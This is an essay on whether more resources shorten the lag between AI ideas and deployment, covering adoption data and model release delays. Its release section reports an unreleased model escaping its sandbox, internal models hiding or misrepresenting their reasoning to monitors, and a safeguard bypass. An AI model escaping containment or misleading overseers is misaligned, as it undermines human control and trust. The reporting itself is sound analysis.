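# Do more compute, capital and researchers shorten the time from an AI idea to its deployment?

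## What counts as the time from an AI idea to deployment?

Many ideas in artificial intelligence (AI) took a long time to come into use. Researchers were already experimenting with neural networks, the kind of program behind today's chatbots, in the 1950s. ChatGPT, the first such chatbot to reach a mass audience, came out in November 2022. The field now has vastly more computing power and money than it had for most of those seventy years, and more researchers too. These resources may bring the next big idea to the public much sooner, but two different delays are involved, and extra resources could shorten one without shortening the other.

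### Some basic terms

A neural network is a large mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, a computer runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over a huge collection of examples. The standard algorithm for calculating the shifts is backpropagation. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) that training takes.

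The transformer is a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017. For each word in a passage, a transformer computes how much every other word matters to it and mixes in information from those words in proportion. This mechanism is called attention. The leading language networks before it mostly processed a passage one word at a time, whereas a transformer can process all the words of a training text at once, which suits chips that do thousands of calculations in parallel. A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is typically a transformer trained mainly to predict the next word across a vast body of text. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date.

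New ideas in AI range from component techniques to whole paradigms. A paradigm is a basic approach to building AI, such as deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers) or the transformer language model. A component technique is an improvement within an existing paradigm, such as a new optimizer (the rule for adjusting the weights) or a variant of attention that needs less compute. A laboratory can use a new optimizer in its next training run and keep its data, its chips and most of its software. Replacing the transformer could mean rebuilding a good part of that. The distinction isn't always clear, since the transformer began as one more network design within deep learning and only later became an approach in its own right. Still, the spread of a component technique in a few months is weak evidence about how long a new paradigm would take.

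### From idea to everyday use

We date an idea from its publication. A working demonstration, usually on a small problem, comes next, though it sometimes appears in the same paper. Adoption is the first use of the technique in a frontier model. Deployment is the release of a system to people outside the lab that built it.

Diffusion, the spread of the system into ordinary use, comes after that and can be quick or slow for reasons that have little to do with research. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, generative AI, which produces content such as text and images, reached about 53% of the population within three years of its mass-market launch, faster than the personal computer or the internet. But in 2025 the share of organizations deploying AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, was still in single digits for nearly every business function.

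Waiting time is the time until someone first has an idea. Development time runs from the idea's first publication to its deployment. To see why the difference matters, suppose that in 2027 a further advance in AI depends on an idea, X, that nobody has had, and compare two worlds.

| | Scarce resources | Abundant resources |
|---|---|---|
| Someone publishes X | 2035 | 2035 |
| Working demonstration | 2038 | 2036 |
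| Adoption in a frontier model | 2043 | 2037 |
| Deployment | 2045 | 2038 |
| Waiting time, counted from 2027 | 8 years | 8 years |
| Development time | 10 years | 3 years |

The right-hand column shows plausible kinds of savings. More staff can run more experiments in parallel, and a laboratory that already owns a large data center doesn't have to build one, which Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates takes about two years at the gigawatt scale. Development therefore takes less than a third as long, and the public gets the system seven years earlier. But the wait for X is eight years in both worlds, so the system could not arrive before 2035 even if more chips cut development time to zero.

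We could just as easily imagine a world in which a larger group of researchers discovers X in 2030. Whether larger groups do so in reality depends on how discoveries happen, and we can't learn that from how quickly a laboratory builds things that others have already discovered.

Historical estimates of the lag from idea to deployment are hard to compare because they use different start and end points. *Datasets Over Algorithms* (Quanto, 2016) reported a count by the scientist Alexander Wissner-Gross, in which AI advances came on average about 18 years after the key algorithm was proposed, but less than three years after the key dataset was released. If that is right, the algorithms existed long before the data needed to use them, which gives some support to the view that more resources shorten development time. But the count works backward from famous successes, so it leaves out algorithms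 that had data and money and still came to nothing. It also doesn't measure how long it took to come up with the algorithms in the first place.

The time is different if other endpoints are chosen. In *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely*, Bouchard (2025) counted 41 years from the invention of backpropagation in 1970 to AlexNet, the image-recognition network that brought deep learning to prominence. AlexNet won its contest in 2012, so 42 is closer. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a 2026 Astral Codex Ten essay, Scott Alexander counted five years from the transformer to ChatGPT.

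The 41 years and the five years measure different stretches of the path from idea to deployment, so the difference between them does not by itself show a dramatic acceleration. AlexNet was a research demonstration, while ChatGPT was a mass-market product. ChatGPT was also not the first deployment of a transformer. Google was using one in its search engine in 2019, which shortens the five years to two. Bouchard conceded that what counts as fast or slow depends on where one starts and ends and which examples one picks.

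Alexander's essay also lists landmark discoveries on the way to today's language models. It dates the multi-layer perceptron, an early layered neural network, to 1967 and modern deep learning to 2010. Bouchard dates backpropagation to 1970, only three years into that 43-year gap, so much of the remaining time was spent developing an existing idea rather than waiting for a new one.

### How much the resources have grown

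Training compute has grown the most by far. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that it has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010. Training a Johns Hopkins University language model from September 2010 took about 5×10^16 operations. Training the 2025 model Grok 4, the largest run in a later Epoch AI summary, took about 5×10^26, or roughly ten billion times as many. Training compute for frontier language models has grown faster since 2020, at about fivefold a year as of November 2026, or some 10,000-fold in total.

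Much of the growth in compute comes from higher spending. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training has risen 3.5-fold a year, while the performance per dollar of AI chips has risen by 49% a year since 2023. Multiplied together, these give growth of about 5.2-fold a year, close to the growth in compute. The periods don't match exactly, so this is only a rough check, but it suggests that listing "more compute" and "more capital" as separate reasons for faster progress partly counts the same thing twice.

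Corporate investment in AI worldwide rose fortyfold in twelve years, from $14.57 billion in 2013 to $581.69 billion in 2025, according to Stanford HAI. It fell from $360.73 billion in 2021 to $201 billion in 2023, then recovered to $253.02 billion in 2024.

The figure is a poor measure of research spending. It adds together private investment, minority stakes, public offerings, and mergers and acquisitions. Mergers and acquisitions came to about $214 billion in 2025, and buying a company changes who owns it without necessarily paying for any new research. The figure also leaves out what large companies spend on their own data centers. Epoch AI reports that capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, and that the leading laboratories probably do not use most of the world's AI compute. The world's total therefore overstates what any one of them could devote to a new idea.

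The number of researchers has grown much less than training compute. Stanford HAI counted about 102,000 AI publications in 2013 and 258,000 in 2024, about 2.5 times as many. (At 4.4-fold growth a year, training compute would have grown more than ten million times over the same eleven years.) Publications are a rough measure of the number of researchers, since some people write many papers and some laboratories publish little. A direct count for 2025 put the number of AI authors and inventors at 220,520 in the United States, 50,460 in India and 48,520 in Germany. The total for the 21 countries counted was about 523,000, but this excludes China, which publishes more AI research than any other country.

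Compute grew the most, by a factor of ten million, and it lets a laboratory build and test the ideas it already has. The number of people who might come up with new ideas grew only by a factor of two and a half. This difference alone doesn't settle the question, because a researcher with more compute can try more ideas. But it is a reason to be careful with claims like "AI has far more resources now," which combine two very different increases.

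These totals also don't separate work on unproven approaches from work on the current one. Richard Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honor. Bouchard cites him as saying that fundamental AI research is hard to fund. That could be true even while AI receives record sums, if very little of the money goes to unusual ideas that might replace the current approach.

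### The dispute, and why it matters for forecasts

Max Roser made the simple version of the hopeful argument in *Artificial intelligence has advanced despite having few resources dedicated to its development*, first published by Our World in Data in 2023. He argued that AI came a long way with small budgets and few researchers, and that because it now has far more of both, we should expect it to keep developing rapidly. This is a reasonable argument about the overall pace of AI, but it does not distinguish between finding ideas and developing them, which is the distinction at the center of the current dispute.

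The bolder claim is that the time from an AI idea to its use has fallen from decades to months since 2017, because laboratories now have the chips, money and staff to try anything promising immediately. One objection is that ideas get harder to find as a field matures, so it takes more and more research to keep progress at the same rate. Another is that paying for more experiments doesn't let a company schedule a fundamental discovery. Some critics also suspect that researchers in large fields favor incremental work, and that unfamiliar ideas get less attention as more people work on familiar ones.

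The answer matters most to people who try to predict when advanced AI will arrive, usually meaning artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can match people at all kinds of intellectual work. Forecasters who think larger and better-trained language models will get there only need to estimate how fast the current approach improves. If they think AGI needs an idea that nobody has had, they must estimate the waiting time until someone has it and add the development time. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes some well-funded researchers who hold this second view.

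It is easy to argue about either discovery time or development time and forget the other. Bouchard wrote that nobody can tell how long it will take to discover a new paradigm, but that getting from conception to a working AGI within seven years was extremely unlikely. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, challenged the second claim in a reply. He pointed out that language models went from a paper or two in 2018 to solving International Math Olympiad problems in 2025, and that a new paradigm would start with far more compute and better software than they had. Bouchard answered that his seven-year judgment was an intuition from watching the field, and doubted that software made for deep learning would be much use outside it. On the evidence offered, I think Byrnes has the better argument, but only about development time, because the rapid development of language models doesn't make it any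 less uncertain when their successor will be discovered.

The key idea may already exist. Byrnes expects the decisive work to look like scattered, obscure papers until very late. Bouchard allowed that a paper with the key insight might exist, but thought its author probably could not get funding. If such a paper exists, its years of neglect count as development time, as they did for backpropagation, and money could shorten them if a funder recognized which paper to back.

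## How quickly do published techniques reach frontier models?

Component techniques are the best-documented AI ideas, because some laboratories list the methods behind a model in a technical report. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) used such reports to catalogue 36 innovations in pretraining, the long first phase in which a language model learns to predict text. He mainly studied how much compute it took to invent them, but he also dated each one, so readers can work out how long they took to come into use.

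The techniques come from Meta's LLaMA (February 2023), Llama 2 (July 2023) and Llama 3 (July 2024), and from DeepSeek-V2 (May 2024) and DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) by the Chinese company DeepSeek. Barnett chose these five models because their developers described the training in detail and because they were the strongest open models of their day, meaning models whose weights anyone can download.

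The table lists half of the catalogue. Each lag is the number of calendar months from a technique's publication date, as given by Barnett, to the first of the five models to use it. An asterisk marks a technique that came from the same company as the model. A token is a word or a piece of a word.

| Technique | What it does | Published | First of the five models | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
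| Multi-head latent attention* | Compresses the data that attention stores about earlier tokens | May 2024 | DeepSeek-V2 | 0 |
| Grouped-query attention | Shares that stored data among parts of the attention mechanism | May 2023 | Llama 2 | 2 |
| Annealing on high-quality data | Ends training on selected data, with ever smaller weight changes | May 2024 | Llama 3 | 2 |
| DeepSeekMoE* | Divides part of the network into many small "experts" and runs only a few per token | Jan 2024 | DeepSeek-V2 | 4 |
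| Auxiliary-loss-free load balancing* | Spreads tokens evenly over the experts with little harm to training | Aug 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | 4 |
| Multi-token prediction | Trains the model to predict several coming tokens, where the usual method predicts one | Apr 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | 8 |
| FlashAttention | Computes the same attention with less use of slow memory | May 2022 | LLaMA | 9 |
| Higher rotary base frequency* | Adjusts the signals for word position to suit longer texts | Sept 2023 | Llama 3 | 10 |
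| FP8-LM | Trains with 8-bit numbers, which are faster but less precise | Oct 2023 | DeepSeek-V3 | 14 |
| Fully sharded data parallelism* | Splits the weights and other training data across many chips | Apr 2023 | Llama 3 | 15 |
| Rotary position embedding | Encodes a token's position by rotating its vector | Feb 2021 | LLaMA | 24 |
| Fill-in-middle | Trains the model to supply a missing passage from the text around it | July 2022 | DeepSeek-V3 | 29 |
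| SwiGLU | Puts an adjustable gate on the signals inside each layer | Feb 2020 | LLaMA | 36 |
| RMSNorm | Rescales the numbers inside the network to keep training stable | Oct 2019 | LLaMA | 40 |
| AdamW | Sets the size of each weight's update from its recent history | Nov 2017 | LLaMA | 63 |
| GPipe | Places successive layers on different chips | Nov 2018 | Llama 3 | 68 |
| Byte-pair encoding | Builds tokens out of frequent letter sequences | Aug 2015 | LLaMA | 90 |
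| Warp specialization | Gives different jobs to different groups of threads on a chip | Feb 2014 | DeepSeek-V3 | 130 |

The median lag across all 36 techniques is about 18 months, and the middle half runs from roughly 8 to 41 months. Fourteen techniques reached frontier models within a year, and twelve took more than three years.

Much of the speed comes from companies using their own inventions. Nine of the 36 techniques were in-house, five at DeepSeek and four at Meta, and their median lag is four months, compared with 29 months for the other 27. A company can build its own technique into a model before publishing it. Multi-head latent attention, for example, first appeared in the report that introduced DeepSeek-V2, so its lag of zero reflects DeepSeek's publication schedule. Barnett also warns that developers tend to cite their own organization's work, which probably overrepresents in-house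 techniques in the list. The 29-month median is therefore a better guide to how fast ideas spread between organizations.

### Fast and slow adoptions

Grouped-query attention is the fastest case of a lab adopting a technique from outside. A transformer runs many copies of the attention mechanism, called heads, and for every earlier token it stores keys and values, the data that the heads look up. In the standard design, each head has its own keys and values. In multi-query attention, a 2019 method, all heads share one set. *Introducing Bode* (2024) explains that grouped-query attention is a compromise between these designs that gives each group of heads one set. The largest Llama 3 model has 128 heads but only eight sets, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), so it stores a sixteenth as many keys and values as the standard design would.

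*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reported using grouped-query attention two months after the paper introducing it came out. Training the largest Llama 2 model took 1.72 million chip-hours, or about five weeks on 2,000 chips, and the chat version took several more months of research, so Meta had probably settled on the design before the paper was public. Its engineers may have heard about the work early, or they may have made the same small change to multi-query attention, the 2019 method, themselves. Counting from 2019, the lag is about four years.

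Multi-token prediction has a similar problem. In April 2024, Gloeckle and colleagues proposed training a model to predict several future tokens at each position so that it learns more from the same text. DeepSeek adopted a modified version eight months later. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes predicting the extra tokens one after another, rather than in parallel as Gloeckle's team had. But *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) also cites a 2020 paper for the general approach, and the delay is four years or more if measured from that paper.

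The lags for the slow cases should be shortened, because LLaMA was often not the first large model to use a technique. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) reports that DeepMind's Gopher used RMSNorm in December 2021, which cuts that lag from 40 months to 26. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) lists DeepMind's Chinchilla as another earlier user. For SwiGLU, Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023), in *LLaMA*, credited Google's PaLM, which came out in April 2022, so the SwiGLU lag also falls to 26 months. OpenAI's GPT-3 used byte-pair encoding in 2020, nearly three years before LLaMA. For rotary embeddings, the LLaMA team credited GPT-Neo, a much smaller open project. Earlier adopters make little difference to the fast cases, since they could shorten the lag for grouped-query attention by at most two months.

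Even after these corrections, two cheap changes to the network's design each took more than two years to reach a frontier model. Neither needed new chips or a new data center, so a shortage of resources is unlikely to explain the delay. Laboratories may have needed time to become convinced that the changes were worth making.

Warp specialization took almost eleven years to reach DeepSeek-V3, but for much of that time nobody had the problem that DeepSeek used it to solve. The technique is more than three years older than the transformer. DeepSeek-V3 sends tokens to experts on many different servers, which creates heavy traffic between chips. DeepSeek set aside 20 processing units on each chip for this traffic and used warp specialization to assign sending, forwarding and receiving to separate groups of threads. Earlier language models may also have used the technique through software libraries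 without citing it.

DeepSeek needed both suitable hardware and testing to train a model with 8-bit numbers. It built on work from 2022 and 2023 and used chips that can do 8-bit arithmetic. It first tested its version on two smaller models, training each on about a trillion tokens, and found that their error stayed within 0.25% of the error at higher precision. It trained the full 671-billion-parameter model this way only after those trials. A company with little compute could not have run them, so more resources plausibly shortened development time here.

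### Adoptions in 2025 and 2026

Barnett's catalogue stops in December 2024. Later technical reports add the following cases, though many of the dates are less exact.

| Technique | Published | Later use | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO* | Feb 2024 | DeepSeek-V3, Dec 2024 | 10 months at most |
| Muon | Late 2024 | Moonlight, early 2025; DeepSeek-V4, 2026 | A few months; a year and a half |
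| Sparse attention | 2019 | GPT-3, 2020; DeepSeek's own version, 2025 | 1 year; 6 years |
| Manifold-constrained hyper-connections* | Around Jan 2026 | DeepSeek-V4, 2026 | 6 months at most |
| Engram* | 2026 | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Sept 2026 | Under 9 months |
| YOCO | 2024 | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Sept 2026, in altered form | About 2 years |
| Hash routing | 2021 | DeepSeek-V4, 2026 | About 5 years |
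| Mamba, combined with attention | Dec 2023 | Nemotron Nano V3, a small model, by July 2026 | Not a frontier adoption |

The in-house techniques again reached frontier models quickly. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) trains a model by trial and reward, sampling a group of answers to the same question and pushing the model toward those that score above the group's average. Hyper-connections widen the main channel between layers into several parallel streams, and DeepSeek's version limits how those streams mix so that signals don't grow out of control in a deep network. Engram adds a large memory from which the model looks up only a few entries at a time.

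Muon, an optimizer by Jordan and colleagues, came from outside the large laboratories, and its history shows what happens between a first trial and a frontier model. The weights of a language model mostly sit in matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. At each step of training, Muon takes a running average of the recent gradients (the directions in which the weights should move to reduce the error) and writes this matrix as M = USVᵀ. The matrices U and V contain directions, and S contains the strength of each. *Musec* (2026) sets out the rule: Muon replaces every nonzero strength with one, so the update becomes

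W_new = W − ηUVᵀ,

where W is the weight matrix and η is the step size. A weak direction therefore gets as large a step as a strong one. Finding U and V exactly would be too slow, so in practice Muon approximates the result with a short series of matrix multiplications.

Moonshot AI, a Chinese laboratory, tried Muon within months on Moonlight, a model with 16 billion parameters. According to *MuonAll* (2025), the team had to add weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, and adjust the size of the updates. *Dion* (April 2025) estimated that in a model the size of the largest Llama 3, with 405 billion parameters, Muon would in theory add about 0.5% to the computation, but existing software repeated work across chips and would add more. DeepSeek later developed its own way to divide the work and used Muon for DeepSeek-V4, whose larger version has 1.6 trillion parameters. By September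 2026, Muon was increasingly used for pretraining, according to *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* (2026).

Muon reached a very large model about a year and a half after publication. At DeepSeek, it replaced AdamW, which dates from 2017. Abundant resources seem to have sped up Muon's adoption, since several well-funded groups could test it at larger and larger scales. But Muon is also a very favorable case, because an optimizer is easy to swap and its benefit shows up early in a training run.

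Techniques that change how a model reads long texts have reached frontier models less evenly. In ordinary attention, the model compares every new token with all the earlier ones, so long documents take a lot of computation. Sparse attention compares it with only a selection of them. OpenAI described a version in 2019 and used a similar one in GPT-3 a year later, but the leading open models of 2023 and 2024 did not use it. DeepSeek brought it back in 2025 with a method that learns which tokens to select. In DeepSeek-V4, sparse attention and compressed storage together cut the computation per token at a length of one million tokens to 27% of the previous model's. The 2019 and 2025 versions share a goal but use largely different methods, so it would be misleading to describe the lag as either one year or six.

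Mamba and a related family of methods called linear attention replace the growing store of earlier tokens with a running summary of fixed size. Hybrid models use such layers for most of the network and ordinary attention for the rest. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports on two of these hybrids, with 30 billion and 72 billion parameters. Muon matched or beat AdamW on both, although AdamW still worked better for one kind of weight in the Mamba layers. Replacing part of the transformer thus affects other choices in the training recipe, which is one reason to expect such replacements to be adopted more slowly than new optimizers.

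Adoption can also be temporary. DeepSeek kept multi-token prediction unchanged in DeepSeek-V4, but later the same year it left the technique out of the main pretraining run for *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). It instead trained a separate component afterward to speed up text generation. A table of first uses doesn't show this change and still lists multi-token prediction as adopted eight months after publication.

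### What closed laboratories hide

All these dates come from laboratories that publish. OpenAI left GPT-4's architecture and training method out of its 2023 report on the model, and Barnett notes that his catalogue omits any techniques that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have invented and used privately. Open models also trail the frontier slightly, and DeepSeek estimated that DeepSeek-V4 was three to six months behind the best closed models.

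Secrecy can make the recorded lags too long or too short. A lag is too long if a closed laboratory quietly adopted the published technique before Meta did. Lags are measured from publication, so if a laboratory invented a technique years before somebody else published it, the recorded lag leaves out those years and is too short. The table also omits techniques that remain secret.

The missing part could be large. *Who is leading in AI?* (Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen, 2023) traced the innovations behind the ten largest publicly documented language models as of June 2023. Google's appeared most often, and OpenAI's about a third as often. The companies that supplied many of the public techniques are therefore among those with the most to gain now from keeping new ones secret.

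### Large ideas

The claim that the path from idea to use has shrunk "from decades to months" is usually based on comparing a large idea, such as backpropagation, with a smaller one, such as grouped-query attention. The times for larger ideas are quite different from those given above.

| Idea | First published | System | Date of system | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 1970 | AlexNet | 2012 | 42 |
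| Diffusion models | 2015 | DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion | 2022 | 7 |
| Transformer | June 2017 | ChatGPT | November 2022 | 5 |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | January 2022 | o1 | September 2024 | Almost 3 |

Diffusion models create images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Chain-of-thought prompting gets a language model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI trained its o1 model to do this at length on its own.

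All four ideas took years or decades. The lags get shorter down the table, but the later ideas also needed less further development. Backpropagation needed computers, data and software that did not exist in 1970, while chain-of-thought prompting began as a way of wording a question to a model that already worked. The endpoints also differ, from a research demonstration to a consumer product, and four famous successes are too few to establish a trend. The table does support a weaker claim, that ideas from 2015 or later reached the public in years, whereas backpropagation took decades to reach even a convincing demonstration.

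"Decades to months" mostly compares a paradigm with a component. A fairer test would compare components with components, and some of those were adopted quickly long before the present boom. The transformer, which Google researchers published in June 2017, used byte-pair encoding, then 22 months old, and layer normalization, the predecessor of RMSNorm, then 11 months old. AlexNet used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, within months of its publication by the same Toronto group. Layer normalization and dropout were thus adopted faster than the 18-month median in Barnett's catalogue, and byte-pair encoding took only four months longer than the median. These are hand-picked cases, though, and the models were tiny by today's standards.

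### Why recent lags look short

Even among components, the newest techniques seem to spread fastest, but this is partly an illusion. Tables of adopted techniques can include last year's techniques only if they have already caught on, so they leave out any that will take eight years.

Suppose a tenth of techniques take one year to reach a frontier model, another tenth take two years, and so on up to ten years. The true average lag is 5.5 years, and we assume it never changes. Of the techniques published four years ago, only the 40% with lags of four years or less have arrived, and their average lag is 2.5 years.

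| Age of the techniques | Share adopted so far | Average lag of those adopted | True average lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 100% | 5.5 years | 5.5 years |
| 7 years | 70% | 4 years | 5.5 years |
| 4 years | 40% | 2.5 years | 5.5 years |
| 2 years | 20% | 1.5 years | 5.5 years |

Because of what statisticians call right truncation, a plot of the third column would make adoption appear to have become more than three times as fast, although nothing had changed.

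Barnett's catalogue has the same problem with recent techniques. Its last model dates from December 2024, so a technique from 2023 or 2024 cannot have a lag of more than 23 months. It has a related problem with older techniques. Its first model dates from February 2023, so a technique from 2019 or earlier cannot have a lag of less than 38 months, however quickly other laboratories took it up.

| Published | Techniques | Median lag | Possible lags |
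|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 or earlier | 10 | About 60 months | 38 months or more |
| 2020 to 2022 | 12 | 26 months | 2 to 59 months |
| 2023 and 2024 | 14 | 5 months | 0 to 23 months |

The median lag falls from five years to five months. Part of that fall may reflect faster adoption, but the dates of the five models would have produced a steep fall anyway. The catalogue is therefore a poor basis for claiming that adoption has accelerated, though it is a good record of what went into these models.

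Hash routing is an example of a missing case that turned up later. In a mixture-of-experts model, a small learned component normally decides which experts handle each token. Hash routing, which Roller and colleagues proposed in 2021, assigns tokens by a fixed rule instead. At the end of 2024, it was not in Barnett's catalogue. DeepSeek then used it in the first few layers of DeepSeek-V4, which gave it a lag of about five years. Nobody knows how many other techniques from the same period have yet to be adopted.

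Researchers publish far more techniques, such as optimizers and attention variants, than laboratories ever use, and the ones that failed, or that nobody tried at scale, have no lag to record. To find out whether adoption has sped up, someone would have to list the promising techniques from, say, 2018 and 2023, including the forgotten ones, and compare what share of each group reached a frontier model within two years. If that share is well under half for both years, the typical published technique hasn't reached a frontier model at all, and a lag of 18 or 29 months doesn't describe it.

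## What delays a finished model's release and use?

A technique can sit in a frontier model for months before anyone outside the laboratory can use it. After the main training run, the developer has to turn the model into a usable assistant, test it for dangerous abilities, decide who gets access and find enough chips to run it. In 2026 the US government also began to intervene in releases. After release, people and firms still have to work out how to use the model.

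### From the end of training to release

A model that has only been pretrained can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. In post-training, the developer trains it further on examples of good answers and rewards it for outputs that people prefer or that pass automatic checks. Testers then try to get it to do harmful things. Their findings often lead to more training, so post-training and testing overlap.

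GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, according to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), and OpenAI released it seven months later, in March 2023. The company spent that time testing the model, attacking it to find weaknesses and improving it, so part of the delay was further development. ChatGPT came out in the middle of this period, running on an older and weaker model.

For the models of 2026, developers have mostly not disclosed when training ended. The nearest available dates are these.

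| Model | Earliest known date | Release | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Training ended, Aug 2022 | General, Mar 2023 | 7 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Internal use began, Feb 24, 2026 | Selected partners, Apr 7, 2026 | 6 weeks |
| GPT-5.5 | Pretraining had reportedly just ended, late Mar 2026 | Paying customers, Apr 23, 2026 | Perhaps a month |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI warned of its possible hacking ability, Aug 18, 2026 | Selected organizations, Sept 3, 2026 | At least 2 weeks |

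Only the GPT-4 row starts from a disclosed end of training, so the table can't show how much the interval has shrunk. The six weeks for Mythos Preview, for instance, leave out whatever Anthropic did before its staff could use the model, and end with a release to a small number of partners rather than the general public. Anthropic's first model of similar ability for general use, Fable 5, came out on June 9, fifteen weeks after staff started using Mythos Preview.

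### Faster and slower releases in 2026

Frequent releases don't mean that each finished model waits less. If a laboratory finishes a model every six weeks and tests each one for seven months, the public still gets a new model every six weeks. New models were coming out quickly in the spring of 2026. GPT-5.5 followed GPT-5.4 by only six weeks, as Goldman (2026) noted in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 amid a shift to rapid-fire AI updates*. OpenAI opened GPT-5.5 to outside software developers a day after its launch, with additional safeguards (*Introducing GPT‑5.5*, 2026).

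Several releases slowed down from June onward. Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, reported that the Trump administration wanted OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with officials approving access customer by customer. Before that, one of Anthropic's models was unavailable for almost three weeks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that the company released one model in two forms. Fable 5 was for general use and had safeguards that block risky requests in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos 5 had those safeguards lifted and went only to vetted partners.

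Three days after the launch, the government put export controls on both forms, which barred foreign nationals from using them. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off access for everybody. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted because Amazon researchers reported that they had got around the safeguards and had Fable 5 identify software flaws. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, but it still trained a new filter that blocks the method more than 99% of the time. The filter also refuses harmless coding requests more often. Fable 5 became available again on July 1.

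Even then, subscribers could use only half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5, and after July 7 they needed separate usage credits. Limits like these ration computing power, and more chips could shorten this part of the delay more directly than any other.

OpenAI also slowed its own work. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the sealed-off environment meant to contain it. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI wrote that it was also being cautious because of early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "critical" level of hacking ability. At that level, a model can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says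 as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) reported that OpenAI slowed the release to add safety tests, then gave the model to selected organizations first. Paying customers were to get it within days.

On September 28 OpenAI delayed that model's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar", as the company's head of safety systems put it. The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against the risk of unauthorized behavior, according to Beaumont (2026), *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. The week before, the company had again paused training of its most advanced models.

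By November, some Anthropic and OpenAI employees doubted that their companies' next models could be released at all. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article based on more than two dozen sources, reports that both companies have internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe these can be released safely. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that it may slow down or hold back even if doing so hurts the company.

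Mills's article is poor evidence of how common the view is, because its sources are anonymous and worried employees may be more willing than others to talk to a reporter. It is better evidence that the worry exists at both companies. The delay of GPT-6.1 Astra had already shown that such worries can stop a release.

The government has since set deadlines for some safety measures, which probably won't delay releases much by themselves. On December 3, six companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed with the White House to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, as Reuters reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also promised minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027, and will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same day. The accord is nonbinding,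 as Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) notes, and the announced terms include neither a minimum testing period nor a veto for the auditor.

### Why more capable models could wait longer

Developers learn less from existing tests as their models improve. Mythos Preview did so well on many of Anthropic's most objective safety tests that they no longer showed its limits. The company had to rely more on performance trends and the impressions of staff who had used the model, and it admitted that both are weaker evidence. New tests take time to build, and the next model may do too well on those to show its limits.

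A capable model may also behave differently when watched. Developers have long monitored models by reading the reasoning that the models write out before answering. According to Mills's sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it. If the sources are right, a clean test result is weaker evidence than it used to be, and the developer needs other evidence before it can release the model.

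Sometimes the developer has to wait for outsiders. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic's Mythos Preview found thousands of serious flaws in operating systems, browsers and other software, and 99% of them were still unrepaired when Anthropic announced the model. Anthropic gave the model to selected defenders so that they could repair their software before attackers got a similar model. The repair time depends largely on the software's maintainers, most of whom don't work for Anthropic.

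Safety checks are also moving to earlier stages. Anthropic reviewed Mythos Preview for 24 hours before letting its staff use it widely, its first such review. OpenAI introduced an alignment evaluation (a test of whether the model behaves as intended) that a model like Astra must pass before internal use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out separate safeguards for research, internal use and release. Anthropic told Mills that it had delayed the pretraining of a recent model to improve security, and any measurement that starts at the end of training would not include that delay.

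More staff can shorten some of this work. In the month before Fable 5 came out, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on its cybersecurity safeguards by moving people from other teams. Adding staff helps when the developer knows what to build. But if nobody knows how to control a model well enough to release it, deploying the idea behind the model has to wait for a new safety idea, and a larger budget may not shorten that wait.

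Developers can also avoid some of the delay by releasing only some of a model's capabilities. Fable 5 performs about as well as Mythos 5 for most purposes, but it hands blocked requests to an older model, so in June the public got Mythos 5's general coding ability without its hacking ability. Developers can also publish what an unreleased model produces. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, so mathematicians have the proof even though they can't use the model.

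### From release to ordinary use

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* that people make bad forecasts because they confuse stages that run at very different speeds.

| Stage | Brooks's estimate | One of his examples |
|---|---|---|
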